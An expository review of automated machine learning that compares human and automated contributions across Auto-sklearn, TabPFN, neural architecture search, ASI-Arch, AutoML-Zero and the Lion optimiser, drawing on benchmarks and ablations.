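Among the winners generally, Guyon and colleagues put the gap at 15% to 35%, excluding a round in which nearly every program crashed. De Bie, De Raedt and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Data Science*, take the gap as evidence that experts could significantly improve the best automatic solutions by hand. Experts probably could, but the gap doesn't measure by how much, because the manual phase also allowed far more computing. When Guyon and colleagues let Auto-sklearn run past its time limit, its scores rose by no more than 20% on about half the datasets, but more than doubled on some others. On a dataset called Wallis, the score doubled suddenly at three times the limit, without human help. However, the experts had to work without knowing what the data meant, so the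 contest may understate what they could add in an ordinary job.

Round 3, which went wrong, is better evidence of what people contributed. The organisers introduced large tables that were mostly zeros. Many programs ran out of memory trying to store every zero, and only one participant's program worked in the blind test. By the end of the manual phase, people had repaired their programs, and the Freiburg team scored 0.81. The repair was simple once someone saw the problem, but it was not among the options any program could choose from.

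De Bie and colleagues also write that Auto-sklearn significantly outperformed human experts in the challenge's human track, but a team of people was using it to compete against other teams of people, many of whom had automatic tools of their own. According to Feurer and colleagues, they won three times in that track with an expert in the loop and weeks of processor time.

A side event compared people with Auto-sklearn more directly. The organisers invited people to try to beat the program on a single dataset, Madeline, by choosing a scikit-learn model and its settings by hand. Nobody succeeded, not even Auto-sklearn's designers. However, the dataset suited the program. Madeline is artificial, with clusters of points at the corners of a five-dimensional cube, and 92% of its columns are irrelevant, so human intuition has very little to work with. The contestants also had to choose from the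 same models as the program, so they could not invent a new feature or bring in a different method, as an expert would normally hope to do to gain an advantage.

The challenge also allows a clearer comparison between experience and search. Abhishek, a leading participant, relied on rules of thumb from past work, while the Freiburg team's Auto-sklearn relied on stored pipelines and Bayesian optimisation. Abhishek's program often began with a better solution, but Auto-sklearn explored more effectively and often finished ahead, so human advice again helped most when time was short.

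*Can AutoML outperform humans?* (Hanussek, Blohm and Kintz, 2020) compared four AutoML tools, including Auto-sklearn, with the best human results on OpenML, a website where people post datasets and scores. At least one tool matched or beat the human record on seven of 12 tasks. Three of the seven were easy tasks on which both sides had perfect scores. The other four were regression tasks, where the goal is to predict a number instead of a category, and few people had worked on them. The tools lost on the three harder classification tasks, but always by less than 1%. That is impressive because the tools had an hour per data split, while the human record for each task was the best of many submitted runs, which totaled more than 1.8 million across the six classification tasks.

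### Replacing the search with a trained network

TabPFN, a neural network for tables, does without most of this machinery. Its developers train one large network in advance, so TabPFN doesn't have to pick a classifier and train it on the user's data. The user gives the network the whole table, including both the rows with known answers and the rows that need predictions. It returns the predictions in a single pass, much as a language model can continue a pattern after seeing a few examples.

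It learns to do this from artificial tables. A generator invents a random system of causes and effects, in which some quantities depend on others through random formulas, and adds noise. It samples rows from this system, makes some of the quantities into columns and picks another as the answer to predict. The training program then hides the answer in some rows and adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the average of

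−log q_θ(y | x, D),

where D is the set of rows with visible answers, x is a row whose answer is hidden, y is that answer and q_θ is the probability the network gives it. Giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and giving it 0.1 costs about 2.3. After millions of such tables, the network has become a general procedure for getting from examples to predictions, and its parameters no longer need to change for each new table.

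People still have to write the generator for such a system, although they don't have to list 15 classifiers. They decide how complicated the causes usually are, which kinds of formula can connect them, how much noise there is, and how categories and missing values arise. The generator is a statistical prior, a statement of which patterns are likely before anyone sees the data, and the network learns to predict as if that prior were true. If all the artificial tables came from stable systems, for example, the network would not be trained to handle customers whose behaviour changes over time. These human assumptions matter as much as those in Auto-sklearn's search space, but they are harder to find, because reading a list of classifiers is easier than working out what tables a random generator will tend to produce.

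*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by comparing 16 types of model on 51 real datasets. It scores them with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A default random forest has a rating of 1,000, and a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. For most types of model, the researchers tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, and they trained about 25 million models in total.

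TabPFN's second version and two other pretrained networks did best on small datasets, even without tuning. But this version of TabPFN accepts at most 10,000 training rows, 500 columns and ten categories, so it could not be used on every dataset. On the wider benchmark, the best ordinary neural networks equalled or beat the long-dominant tree methods when given enough time for tuning and ensembling. The best results overall came from ensembles that combined different types of model, as Auto-sklearn had done ten years earlier.

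Some of the people behind TabArena also make products that it tests. Frank Hutter, who worked on Auto-WEKA and Auto-sklearn, is affiliated with Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN. Several others work for Amazon, which created AutoGluon, the benchmark's reference system. The benchmark's code and results are public, so competitors can check them.

TabArena has no human contestants, so it doesn't test whether experts would still do better. It does show how much human work a fair automatic comparison needs. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept only 51. A program could remove duplicates and tables of the wrong size, but people had to read about each remaining dataset to check whether it came from a real prediction problem and whether someone had accidentally leaked the answers into the columns. Erickson and colleagues also worked with each model's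 creators, where they could, to choose the range of settings to search. They then searched those ranges at random instead of using Bayesian optimisation, so much of the skill in the tuning lay in the experts' choice of ranges.

### What people learned from the results

Some lessons from automated searches apply to many datasets. Feurer and colleagues spent 10.7 years of processor time comparing Auto-sklearn's classifiers on 13 representative datasets. Four methods that combine many decision trees or other simple models were the most dependable. Support vector machines, which separate categories with a boundary, ranged from excellent to useless across datasets. The version that allows curved boundaries had the lowest error on one artificial dataset, at 6.78%, but on a table with 389,278 training rows it was given an error of 100%, the score for runs that exceed their limits. Knowing just this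 could save a beginner a lot of time on the next problem.

The lesson that has lasted best is that ensembles help. More than 80% of the ChaLearn participants used them, including all the top-ranked ones. The organisers' starter code already included an ensemble, which may have influenced the participants, and researchers had known for years that combining models helps. TabArena's much larger experiment led to the same conclusion. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims of record performance, reports as a key finding of TabArena that a model reaches its full potential only when an ensemble combines several of its tuned versions. Automation provided stronger evidence for this existing idea than anyone could have gathered by hand.

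Rules about when to use which method have been harder to extract. Guyon and colleagues compared default with tuned settings for four basic methods on the challenge datasets. Tuning usually helped, partly because it could optimize the score used for each task, but sometimes the defaults were better. They then tried to predict from a dataset's description which of the four methods would win. The datasets separated into fairly clear groups, and the balance between categories and the share of missing values seemed to matter most. However, the order of importance changed when they repeated the analysis on different samples of the datasets, so thirty datasets were too few to produce a reliable rule.

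Individual users also report learning from these tools. For *Whither AutoML?* (2021), Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML at work, from beginners to machine learning researchers. Six said they had learned something from the record of a tool's search, such as a new modelling technique, how to implement an algorithm, or which models do well on a certain type of task. A biomedical researcher said the tool had found models she would never have tried and that beat her usual choices. A data scientist at a travel company looked at 50 models in the time a team working manually needed for two or three, and learned more about which variables mattered.

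Several then used what they had seen to do better than the tool. An engineer at a social network ran AutoML on unusual tasks to learn what performance to expect, and then tried to beat it by hand. When the biomedical researcher once received a very complicated pipeline for a regression problem, she restricted the search to elastic net, a simple linear method, and got a better result. Khuat and colleagues hoped that people would learn from the system in this way and then improve the next attempt, but the evidence that they did is only what participants remembered. Nine of the 16 came to the study through personal connections, and nobody tested whether the participants' later work was better than that of colleagues who had spent the same time practising without a tool.

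Learning from these tools also depended on being able to inspect the models they produced. A data scientist at a healthcare company chose a commercial tool partly to learn from its advanced methods. The tool reported 94% accuracy, but the team got nothing close to that when they ran the model themselves. They spent a couple of hours examining the model, found its structure extremely hard to use, and eventually went back to building models by hand. TabPFN could be even less instructive, because it predicts without searching and so leaves no list of failed and successful designs to study.

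## Neural architecture search and the human choice of options

Auto-sklearn can choose only among models that people have written. In neural architecture search, a program designs part or all of the model. To test how much the search contributes, researchers have replaced it with random choices and measured how much worse the results become.

### A network that designs networks

A neural network's architecture is how many layers it has, what each layer computes and which layers feed into which. Zoph and Le (2016) noted in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* that a list of choices can describe an architecture, so they trained a neural network, the controller, to write such lists.

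They tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. A convolutional network finds patterns in a picture by sliding small filters across it. For each layer, the controller chose the filter height and width (each 1, 3, 5 or 7), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and which earlier layers to connect to the new one. At each step it assigned each option a probability, drew one at random with those odds, and used the result in making its next choice.

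A program then built the network, trained it on 45,000 images and measured its accuracy on another 5,000. The cube of that accuracy was the controller's reward, R. Since no formula links a filter's width to the final accuracy, Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a rule for learning by trial and error:

θ ← θ + α · (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) · (Rₖ − b)

Here, θ stands for the controller's parameters and α for the step size. The batch contains m architectures, numbered by k, and aₜ is the choice at step t. The term ∇ log P is the direction that makes this choice more likely, and b is a running average of earlier results.

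Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0.70 and a new network scores 0.76. The rule makes every choice in that network slightly more likely. If the next network scores 0.60, all of its choices become less likely, including any good ones. The method needs many networks for the good choices to stand out. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 in total, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors.

| Network | Who designed it | Parameters | Test error |
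|---|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, no pooling | Search | 4.2 million | 5.50% |
| 39 layers, with pooling | Search, in a space people had revised | 7.1 million | 4.47% |
| The same, with 40 more filters per layer | Search, then enlarged by people | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| DenseNet, small | People | 7.0 million | 4.10% |
| DenseNet, large | People | 27.2 million | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC | People | 25.6 million | 3.46% |

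The 3.65% error rate rivals the best human designs, but reaching it took a lot of human intervention. When the controller also had to choose how far each filter moves at a time, the larger search space led to a worse network, with 6.01% error. Zoph and Le then allowed pooling layers, which shrink the image, at two fixed positions, and had the controller design blocks of three layers instead of single layers. These changes lowered the error to 4.47%, and adding filters by hand lowered it to 3.65%. Before the filters were added, the network had about 7 million parameters, and the human design of that size still had a lower error.

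The search also used ideas that people had given it. The 15-layer network had many skip connections, which carry data past a layer, and without them its error rose to 7.97%. Skip connections were among the options because successful human designs already used them.

### Searching for one small part

A year later, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, greatly reduced the computation the search needed by having it design less. Human designs often repeat the same small arrangement of layers many times, so the controller now designed only such arrangements, called cells. It designed a normal cell, which keeps the image the same size, and a reduction cell, which halves the image's height and width.

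Each cell has five blocks. For each block, the controller picks two inputs from earlier results, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine them. That makes five choices per block and 50 for both cells. People decided the rest, including the order of the cells, how many times they repeat and how many filters the network starts with. They also wrote the list of 13 operations, choosing those that were most common in published networks. The controller can combine these operations in new ways but cannot add to the list.

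The search took four days on 500 processors, while the earlier one had taken 28 days on 800. The researchers then stacked more copies of the best cells to build NASNet, a network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Although the cells had never been tuned on ImageNet, NASNet reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published human design. An unpublished human design had the same accuracy but needed 42.3 billion multiplications and additions per image, compared with 23.8 billion for NASNet.

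On CIFAR-10, whether NASNet beat a human design depended on how people trained the networks. The largest NASNet had an error of 2.97%, slightly worse than the 2.86% of Shake-Shake, a human-designed network of similar size. With cutout, a training trick that hides a random square of each picture, NASNet's error fell to 2.40% and Shake-Shake's to 2.56%. Cutout lowered NASNet's error by 0.57 points, more than the difference between the two designs in either comparison.

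Zoph and colleagues also tried choosing cells at random. After short training runs, the controller's best network was more than a point better than the best random one. But the gap was smaller than in the original work, which they took as a sign that they had built a good search space. Elsken and colleagues note that many later searches also used cells, partly because cells make the search space much smaller.

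### Random designs from the same search space

If a search space is good enough, random choices from it might do nearly as well as a clever search. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested this by comparing random search with DARTS, a leading method that blends all the options and gradually learns how much weight to give each. Earlier papers had also compared their methods with random search, but tried very few random designs. The paper that introduced ENAS, another leading method, tried only one, and the DARTS paper tried eight on one task and 24 on the other.

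Li and Talwalkar tested two more efficient versions of random search, with about as much computing as DARTS used. In the first, every random design trained briefly, the best quarter continued for four times as long, and the process repeated. This let them try more than 300 designs on one task and more than 700 on the other. In the second, all designs shared one set of parameters, so the program could score each design in less than a minute without training it from scratch.

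The tasks were CIFAR-10 and the Penn Treebank, a standard test for language models. The Penn Treebank score is perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search as in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared parameters | 55.5 | 2.85% |
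| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

Most of the apparent advantage of DARTS came from the weak comparison, but some of it remained on images, and the best random results were partly luck. When the random search with shared parameters was repeated on the Penn Treebank, it gave a worse perplexity of 56.5, and six runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92% error. Li and Talwalkar had also tuned that search by hand. They found that none of 12 recent papers at leading conferences had released everything needed to reproduce its results exactly, so some of the other published gains may also have been luck.

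Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, went further and removed the search altogether. They took eight methods and five image datasets. For each pair, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random designs from the same space, and trained all 16 in the same way. Their measure was

RI = 100 × (accuracy of searched designs − accuracy of random designs) / accuracy of random designs.

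The searched designs were worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons and more than 1% better in only seven. Just one method, PDARTS, beat the random designs on all five datasets. The methods did better on CIFAR-10, where their developers had tuned them, than on most of the other datasets.

Yang and colleagues then looked for what did make a difference on CIFAR-10, mostly using the DARTS search space.

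| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Using the best search method instead of random designs | +0.69 points |
| Using the full set of training tricks instead of none | More than +3 points |
| Replacing the usual operations with deliberately crude ones | −0.18 points |
| Repeating training with a different random seed | 0.13 points up or down, on average |

By these figures, people's training methods contributed several times as much as the best search. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the full set of tricks included wider networks and training for two and a half times as long, so some of the gain came from extra computing. The third row comes closest to measuring the guidance a search receives from people, since it replaces one human choice, the list of operations, with a worse one. That list mattered very little. Yang and colleagues think the important human choice was the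 overall structure of the cells, but they did not test this by removing that structure.

They also trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space in full. The worst had an accuracy of 96.18%, the best 97.56% and the average 97.03%. Even a perfect search could therefore gain little in this space, although going from the average to the best would remove 18% of the errors. The result is weaker evidence about searches in wider spaces, such as the one Zoph and Le started with, because a wider space would contain many bad designs to avoid and perhaps some much better ones to find.

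These experiments taught people a useful lesson, that they should work on an image classifier's training method before the details of its cell. But they learned this by comparing random designs, not from the searches.

### Language models as architects

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, tried to avoid a fixed set of options by having language models write new architectures as code. The paper first appeared as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* and compared its results with AlphaGo's most famous move. The revised version has a more modest title and reports 105 record designs instead of 106.

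Their system, ASI-Arch, worked on linear attention. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every word attends to every earlier word, so doubling a text's length quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with each word, so the work only doubles. The search started from DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention.

Three agents, all built on language models, repeat a cycle. The Researcher receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top 50, and three relevant notes from a library that summarises about 100 human papers. It writes an idea and the code for it. Automatic checks reject near-copies of earlier ideas and code with obvious faults. The Engineer trains a small model with 20 million parameters, fixing bugs if necessary. The Analyzer then compares the result with similar designs and writes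 down what seems to have helped, for later rounds to use. Each design receives the score

fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + judge],

where the two Δs are improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and in test accuracy, and σ limits how much a single very large improvement can count. The judge is a language model that rates qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance.

People still set limits on the search. They instructed the Researcher to keep the layer's inputs, outputs and main sizes, to process text in chunks, and to avoid any method whose computation grows with the square of the text's length. A human design, Gated DeltaNet, also marked the top of the judge's originality scale, scoring 10 out of 10, while the earlier DeltaNet scored 5.

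The system ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet at the smallest size. The researchers tested about 150 of them with 340 million parameters, and 105 beat the human designs. They then trained five of these with 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01% over 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human design. It led DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's lead of 0.34.

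Critics online suspected that such gains were random variation, or that thousands of trials had fitted the designs to the tests. Both suspicions have some support. The winner gained 1.52 points on the eight tests used during the search, but only 0.25 on six new ones. Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet on average, and nearly seven points lower on one test, which suggests that the scores are noisy, and Xu and colleagues give no margins of error. However, Mamba2, which this search had not fitted to the tests, also did better on the original eight than on the new six. All five finalists also predicted Wikipedia text better than DeltaNet, and prediction is usually a steadier measure than test scores. The search probably produced a real but small improvement.

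The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. Since linear attention is meant to save computing, a fair comparison would have given DeltaNet the same extra time and memory.

A language model classified where the ideas in each design had come from, attributing 51.7% to the library of human papers, 38.2% to the system's own experiments and 10.1% to original invention. Among the 105 best designs, the original share was only 6.6% and the share from experiments rose to 44.8%. These figures are weak evidence because they rely on one model inferring how other models arrived at their designs. To test whether people had to prepare the library, Xu and colleagues had another language model select and summarise papers, and the search did about as well. A program can therefore prepare the library, but people had still written most or all of the papers.

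Their comparison with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program for evolving code, gives a better estimate of how much human guidance contributed. ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve each made 120 attempts with the same language model. The best test accuracy was 35.00% for ASI-Arch and 34.05% for OpenEvolve, compared with 32.05% for DeltaNet. The procedures that people had built specially for this problem therefore added about 0.95 percentage points, a third of the total gain over DeltaNet. Each system ran only once, so this figure is rough.

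ASI-Arch may also have produced insight that applies to other models. The best designs tended to send information along several paths and let the network adjust the balance between them for each input. The system turned such patterns into rules and applied them to three other families of models. Accuracy rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA, which had started well behind the others. But the researchers reported only a selected variant from each family. They also did not run the same system on these models without the rules, so the gains might have come from a fresh search rather than from what it had learned on DeltaNet.

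No group outside the original team appears to have replicated the results. The team reran the search twice on a smaller scale and saw similar progress. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, extended the method to choosing training data and designing learning algorithms. They reprint the earlier scores for the largest models, but say these models were trained on 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text, instead of the 15 billion reported in the earlier paper. They also tested what parts of the system contributed by removing them, but did so on a puzzle about packing 26 circles into a square. On that puzzle, human knowledge sped up early progress without limiting later results, much as stored pipelines did for Auto-sklearn.

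*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) is another attempt at the same problem. It matches compute budgets, which addresses one weakness of the ASI-Arch comparison. It also warns that agents may overlook earlier work, or raise test scores without improving a model's broader abilities.

### Which designs people adopted

A team of researchers, mostly at Google, designed the transformer by hand and published it in 2017, the same year as NASNet. Zoph and Le's search for language models could not have found it, however long it ran, because the search space contained only recurrent cells, which read one word after another.

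People also designed most of the well-known later changes to the transformer, including rotary position encoding, which represents how far apart words are, and grouped-query attention, which saves memory. A partial exception is Swish, a simple function that a network applies to its numbers. Google researchers, including Zoph and Le, found it by automated search in 2017, and many language models now use it inside a layer that a person designed. But other people had already proposed the same function under the name SiLU.

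Zoph and Le's recurrent cell, which was meant to improve on the LSTM, a human design from 1997, had less success. It achieved a perplexity of 62.4 on the Penn Treebank, against 66.0 for the best earlier model, and they added it to TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. But in figures that Li and Talwalkar collected, an LSTM with a better way of preventing overfitting had a perplexity of 57.3, while Zoph and Le's cell, in a network of about the same size, had 64.0.

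Search has had more influence on small image networks for phones. Google developed MobileNetV3 in 2019 by combining automated search with changes made by hand, and *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) still uses it as a starting point for new searches. One experiment in that paper shows how the choice of score can decide what a search finds. Some searches started from a network with attention, the main component of a transformer, and scored each design after a single pass through the training data. Attention is slow to train, so designs that kept it scored badly, and the best design had lost all its attention modules. Removing attention was right for such short training, but anyone who took the result as general advice would have given up on transformers.

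It is too early to say whether anyone will adopt the ASI-Arch designs. *Linear Attention Architectures* compares four recent designs, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2, none of which came from ASI-Arch. If the next widely used architecture does come from automated search, outsiders may be unable to tell from the published model. *ArchSpace* (2026) points out that teams such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi introduce architectural changes with their new models, but that the experiments behind most models are not public.

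## Learning algorithms found by search

Architecture searches change a network's structure but not how it learns. Nearly all modern networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts numbers in the network called weights. For each weight, backpropagation computes a gradient, which shows how the error would change if the weight increased slightly. An update rule then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. People developed these methods over decades, and three projects at Google have since tried to find learning methods by search.

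### Starting from empty programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) gave the search in *AutoML-Zero* 65 mathematical operations and no machine learning concepts. They chose the operations by imagining a school curriculum that stops just before calculus, so the list includes addition, sines, matrix multiplication and random numbers, but no derivatives. The search had to find a way to compute gradients for any program that used them.

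Every program has three parts. Setup puts starting values into a small memory, Predict turns an example into a prediction, and Learn receives the right answer and can change the memory. To score a program, the system runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs Predict alone on validation examples.

At the start, all three parts are empty in every program. In a population of 100, one evolutionary cycle goes as follows:

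1. The system deletes the oldest program, however good it is.
2. It draws ten of the others at random and picks the one with the best score.
3. It copies that program.
4. Nine times out of ten, it also mutates the copy. A mutation inserts or deletes an instruction, replaces all of one part with random instructions, or changes a detail such as a constant.

For example, a mutation might give Learn an instruction that subtracts the prediction from the right answer. This is useless until later mutations add three more instructions, which multiply the difference by a learning rate, multiply that by the input, and add the result to the weights. With all four, a program can learn a straight-line relationship, and its descendants will soon take over the population.

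Useful programs are very rare in such a space. When Real and colleagues tested random programs on straight-line data, only about one in ten million beat the standard method, even with the operations and program length limited to what a known solution needs. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this problem. On data from a small neural network, random search found nothing. Random designs had done well in architecture search because people had already filled those search spaces with good options.

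### What evolution rediscovered

In one experiment, small random neural networks supplied the right answers. When the search used only one of these networks, evolution copied its weights into the program as constants. When the search used 100 networks with different weights, copying no longer worked, and evolution produced a two-layer network that learned by backpropagation. However, the researchers had allowed only the operations that such a network needs and had fixed the number of instructions in each part of the program, so they had built much of the solution into the search.

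The main experiment removed these hints. Each task was to tell apart two classes of picture from CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny photographs used in the architecture searches. A random projection first reduced each picture to between 8 and 256 numbers. The search ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days, or about 137 years of processor time. In 13 of 20 runs, the best program beat a human-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used.

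Real and colleagues then took the best program of all, tuned its constants for full-size pictures, and gave two human methods the same amount of computing for tuning. These are the accuracies on two-class tasks:

| Pictures | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| Small ImageNet pictures | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
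| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

The evolved program is better than both, but a two-layer network was a weak baseline by 2020. The search could not have found a convolutional network, which is far better at recognising pictures, because its programs had no practical way to express one.

To see why the program worked, the researchers removed one feature at a time and retuned the rest. Its most valuable feature was making predictions with the sum of the weights from all training steps instead of the latest weights. Removing this lowered accuracy by 4.11 points. The drop was 1.46 points without multiplying two versions of the input together, 1.20 without scaling every gradient to the same length, and 0.16 without adding noise to the input. Researchers already knew versions of all four ideas.

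Further runs started from a working neural network and made the task harder in one of three ways. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a step that adds noise inside the network, and none did with 800 examples. With very short training, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training was longer. An experienced engineer would try both of these remedies. With ten classes of picture instead of two, 24 of 30 runs computed the learning rate from the average of the weights, and none of the two-class runs did. This is the finding most likely to be new, but Real and colleagues do not know why it helps.

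People still chose the tasks, the size of the memory and the division into three parts. They also decided that a program would see one example at a time, which ruled out methods that compare examples within a batch. People also had to fix some of the programs after the search. These programs used another quantity, such as the length of a vector, as their learning rate. Its value happened to suit the small tasks, but it was wrong for larger pictures and accuracy collapsed, so someone had to find the line in the code and replace it with a constant that could be tuned.

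### Swish and the value of a rediscovery

AutoML-Zero showed that a search can find ideas that took people decades to develop, but an engineer who already knew those ideas would learn little from its programs. Swish is a less clear-cut case. A 2017 search found this activation function, which other people had already proposed as SiLU.

Networks apply an activation function such as Swish between layers, because without one a stack of layers could represent nothing more complicated than a single layer can. The usual choice had been ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Swish is

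f(x) = x · 1/(1 + e^(−βx)),

where β is a constant or a number the network learns. With β = 1, an input of 2 gives 1.76 and an input of −1 gives −0.27, where ReLU would give 2 and 0. As β grows, Swish approaches ReLU, and at β = 0 it is the straight line x/2. The most striking difference from ReLU, according to *Comprehensive Survey of Complex-Valued Neural Networks* (2024), is the dip below zero for negative inputs.

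*Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes Swish as the first activation function found by automated search, but credits the version with β = 1 to Elfwing and colleagues. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, lists Swish as an adjustable variant of the function from Elfwing and colleagues.

Who proposed the formula first matters less for judging what a search can do. The search program found a useful formula without drawing on the earlier proposal, although people had set up the search. The paper would have offered little to someone who already used SiLU, but it was useful to most engineers, who used ReLU. *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) reports that Swish consistently beat ReLU, even in networks whose other settings people had chosen to suit ReLU. That evidence probably did more to persuade people to use Swish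 than the formula did, and it came from experiments that people ran after the search had finished.

### Lion, an optimiser found by changing Adam

Three of the four people behind AutoML-Zero also worked on *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023). This time the researchers supplied neural networks and backpropagation and searched only for an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.

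The search started from AdamW, the most widely used version of a human-designed optimiser called Adam. For each weight w, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square. Lion, the optimiser that came out of the search, keeps only m. With the usual constants, and without some small corrections in AdamW, the two rules are:

| AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|
| m ← 0.9m + 0.1g | c = 0.9m + 0.1g |
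| v ← 0.999v + 0.001g² | w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw) |
| w ← w − η(m/√v + λw) | m ← 0.99m + 0.01g |

Here η is the learning rate, and λ sets the strength of weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. The sign function returns +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one.

In an invented example, a weight is 0.5, m = 0.2, v = 0.04, the new gradient is −1, and weight decay is off. Both rules first compute 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.08.

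- AdamW updates v to 0.04096, whose square root is about 0.202, and divides 0.08 by it to get 0.395. At a learning rate of 0.001, the weight falls to 0.4996.
- Lion uses only the fact that 0.08 is positive. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the weight falls to 0.4999. It then updates m to 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.188.

Lion would have taken the same step if the blend had been 0.8 instead of 0.08. Every weight moves by the full learning rate at each step, so Lion needs a smaller learning rate than AdamW. Lion also uses less memory because it stores one average instead of two. In one example from Chen and colleagues, training an image model took at least 16 of Google's chips with AdamW and eight with Lion.

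### How the search produced Lion

The evolutionary cycle was much like AutoML-Zero's. The search used 45 mathematical functions and began with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. The system scored each program by using it to train a small model, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip. The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days.

Starting from AdamW gave the search a lot of guidance. When Chen and colleagues tried more than two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, the best was still much worse than AdamW. But the search did more than tune AdamW's constants. A version that could change only those constants did clearly worse than the full search, even with four times as much compute.

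Many of the winning programs suited only the small models. As a search went on, scores on its own tasks kept rising while scores on larger tasks began to fall. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on a task ten times larger. Those that beat the baseline went on to a task a hundred times larger. The models the researchers finally wanted to train could be more than 10,000 times larger than those in the search.

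The program that survived was much longer than Lion. Software first removed instructions with no effect on the result, which typically made up about 70% of a program late in a search. People then simplified what was left:

- Two instructions limited the size of the gradient and took its arcsine. Removing them did not reduce quality.
- Three instructions squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result. That is a roundabout way to find the number's sign.
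- A hyperbolic cosine wrote its result into a variable that the next step overwrote.
- Two averaging steps, with constants 0.899 and 1.109, became one with constant 0.99.

The last change left a rule only roughly equivalent to the one the search found. Multiplying the original constants gives 0.997, but rounding them first to 0.9 and 1.1 gives 0.99, so the weight on old gradients decays about three times as fast in the published rule. People wrote the final version of Lion, though they did not think of its main idea.

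Part of that idea was also old. Human designs such as signSGD already used the sign of the gradient or of its running average. Lion added separate constants, 0.9 for the blend that sets the direction and 0.99 for the memory of past gradients. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained an image model with a single constant for both. Its accuracy was 79.54% with 0.9 and 79.90% with 0.99, compared with 80.77% for Lion and 80.12% for AdamW. Without separate constants, the rule was less accurate than AdamW, the human design it started from. Earlier searches for optimisers could not have found the two-constant design, because they did not allow changes to how the average was kept.

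### How Lion has fared

Chen and colleagues compared Lion with AdamW, or with a memory-saving relative called Adafactor for the largest models.

| Model and test | AdamW or Adafactor | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, photographs, plain training | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| ViT-B/16, photographs, heavily altered training pictures | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 76.34% | 76.45% |
| BASIC-L, photographs, no training on the test's own categories | 85.7% | 88.3% |
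| Language model with 7.5 billion parameters, 21 comprehension tests | 61.3% | 61.7% |

Lion also matched AdamW's final quality on an image generator with 2.3 times fewer training steps, and Google used it to train the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. The language results were weaker. On two small collections of text, Lion trained some models 1.5 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. On a much larger collection, models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with Adafactor, and Chen and colleagues consider text prediction a more reliable measure than the comprehension tests.

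Later comparisons by other groups agree with the less favourable result. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned eleven optimisers separately on language models. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but its disadvantage grew with model size. They found that careless tuning of AdamW can explain many claims that other optimisers train faster. Changing only the learning rate in one popular recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Using AdamW's settings for Lion would also have been unfair, since Lion worked best with about six times as much weight decay.

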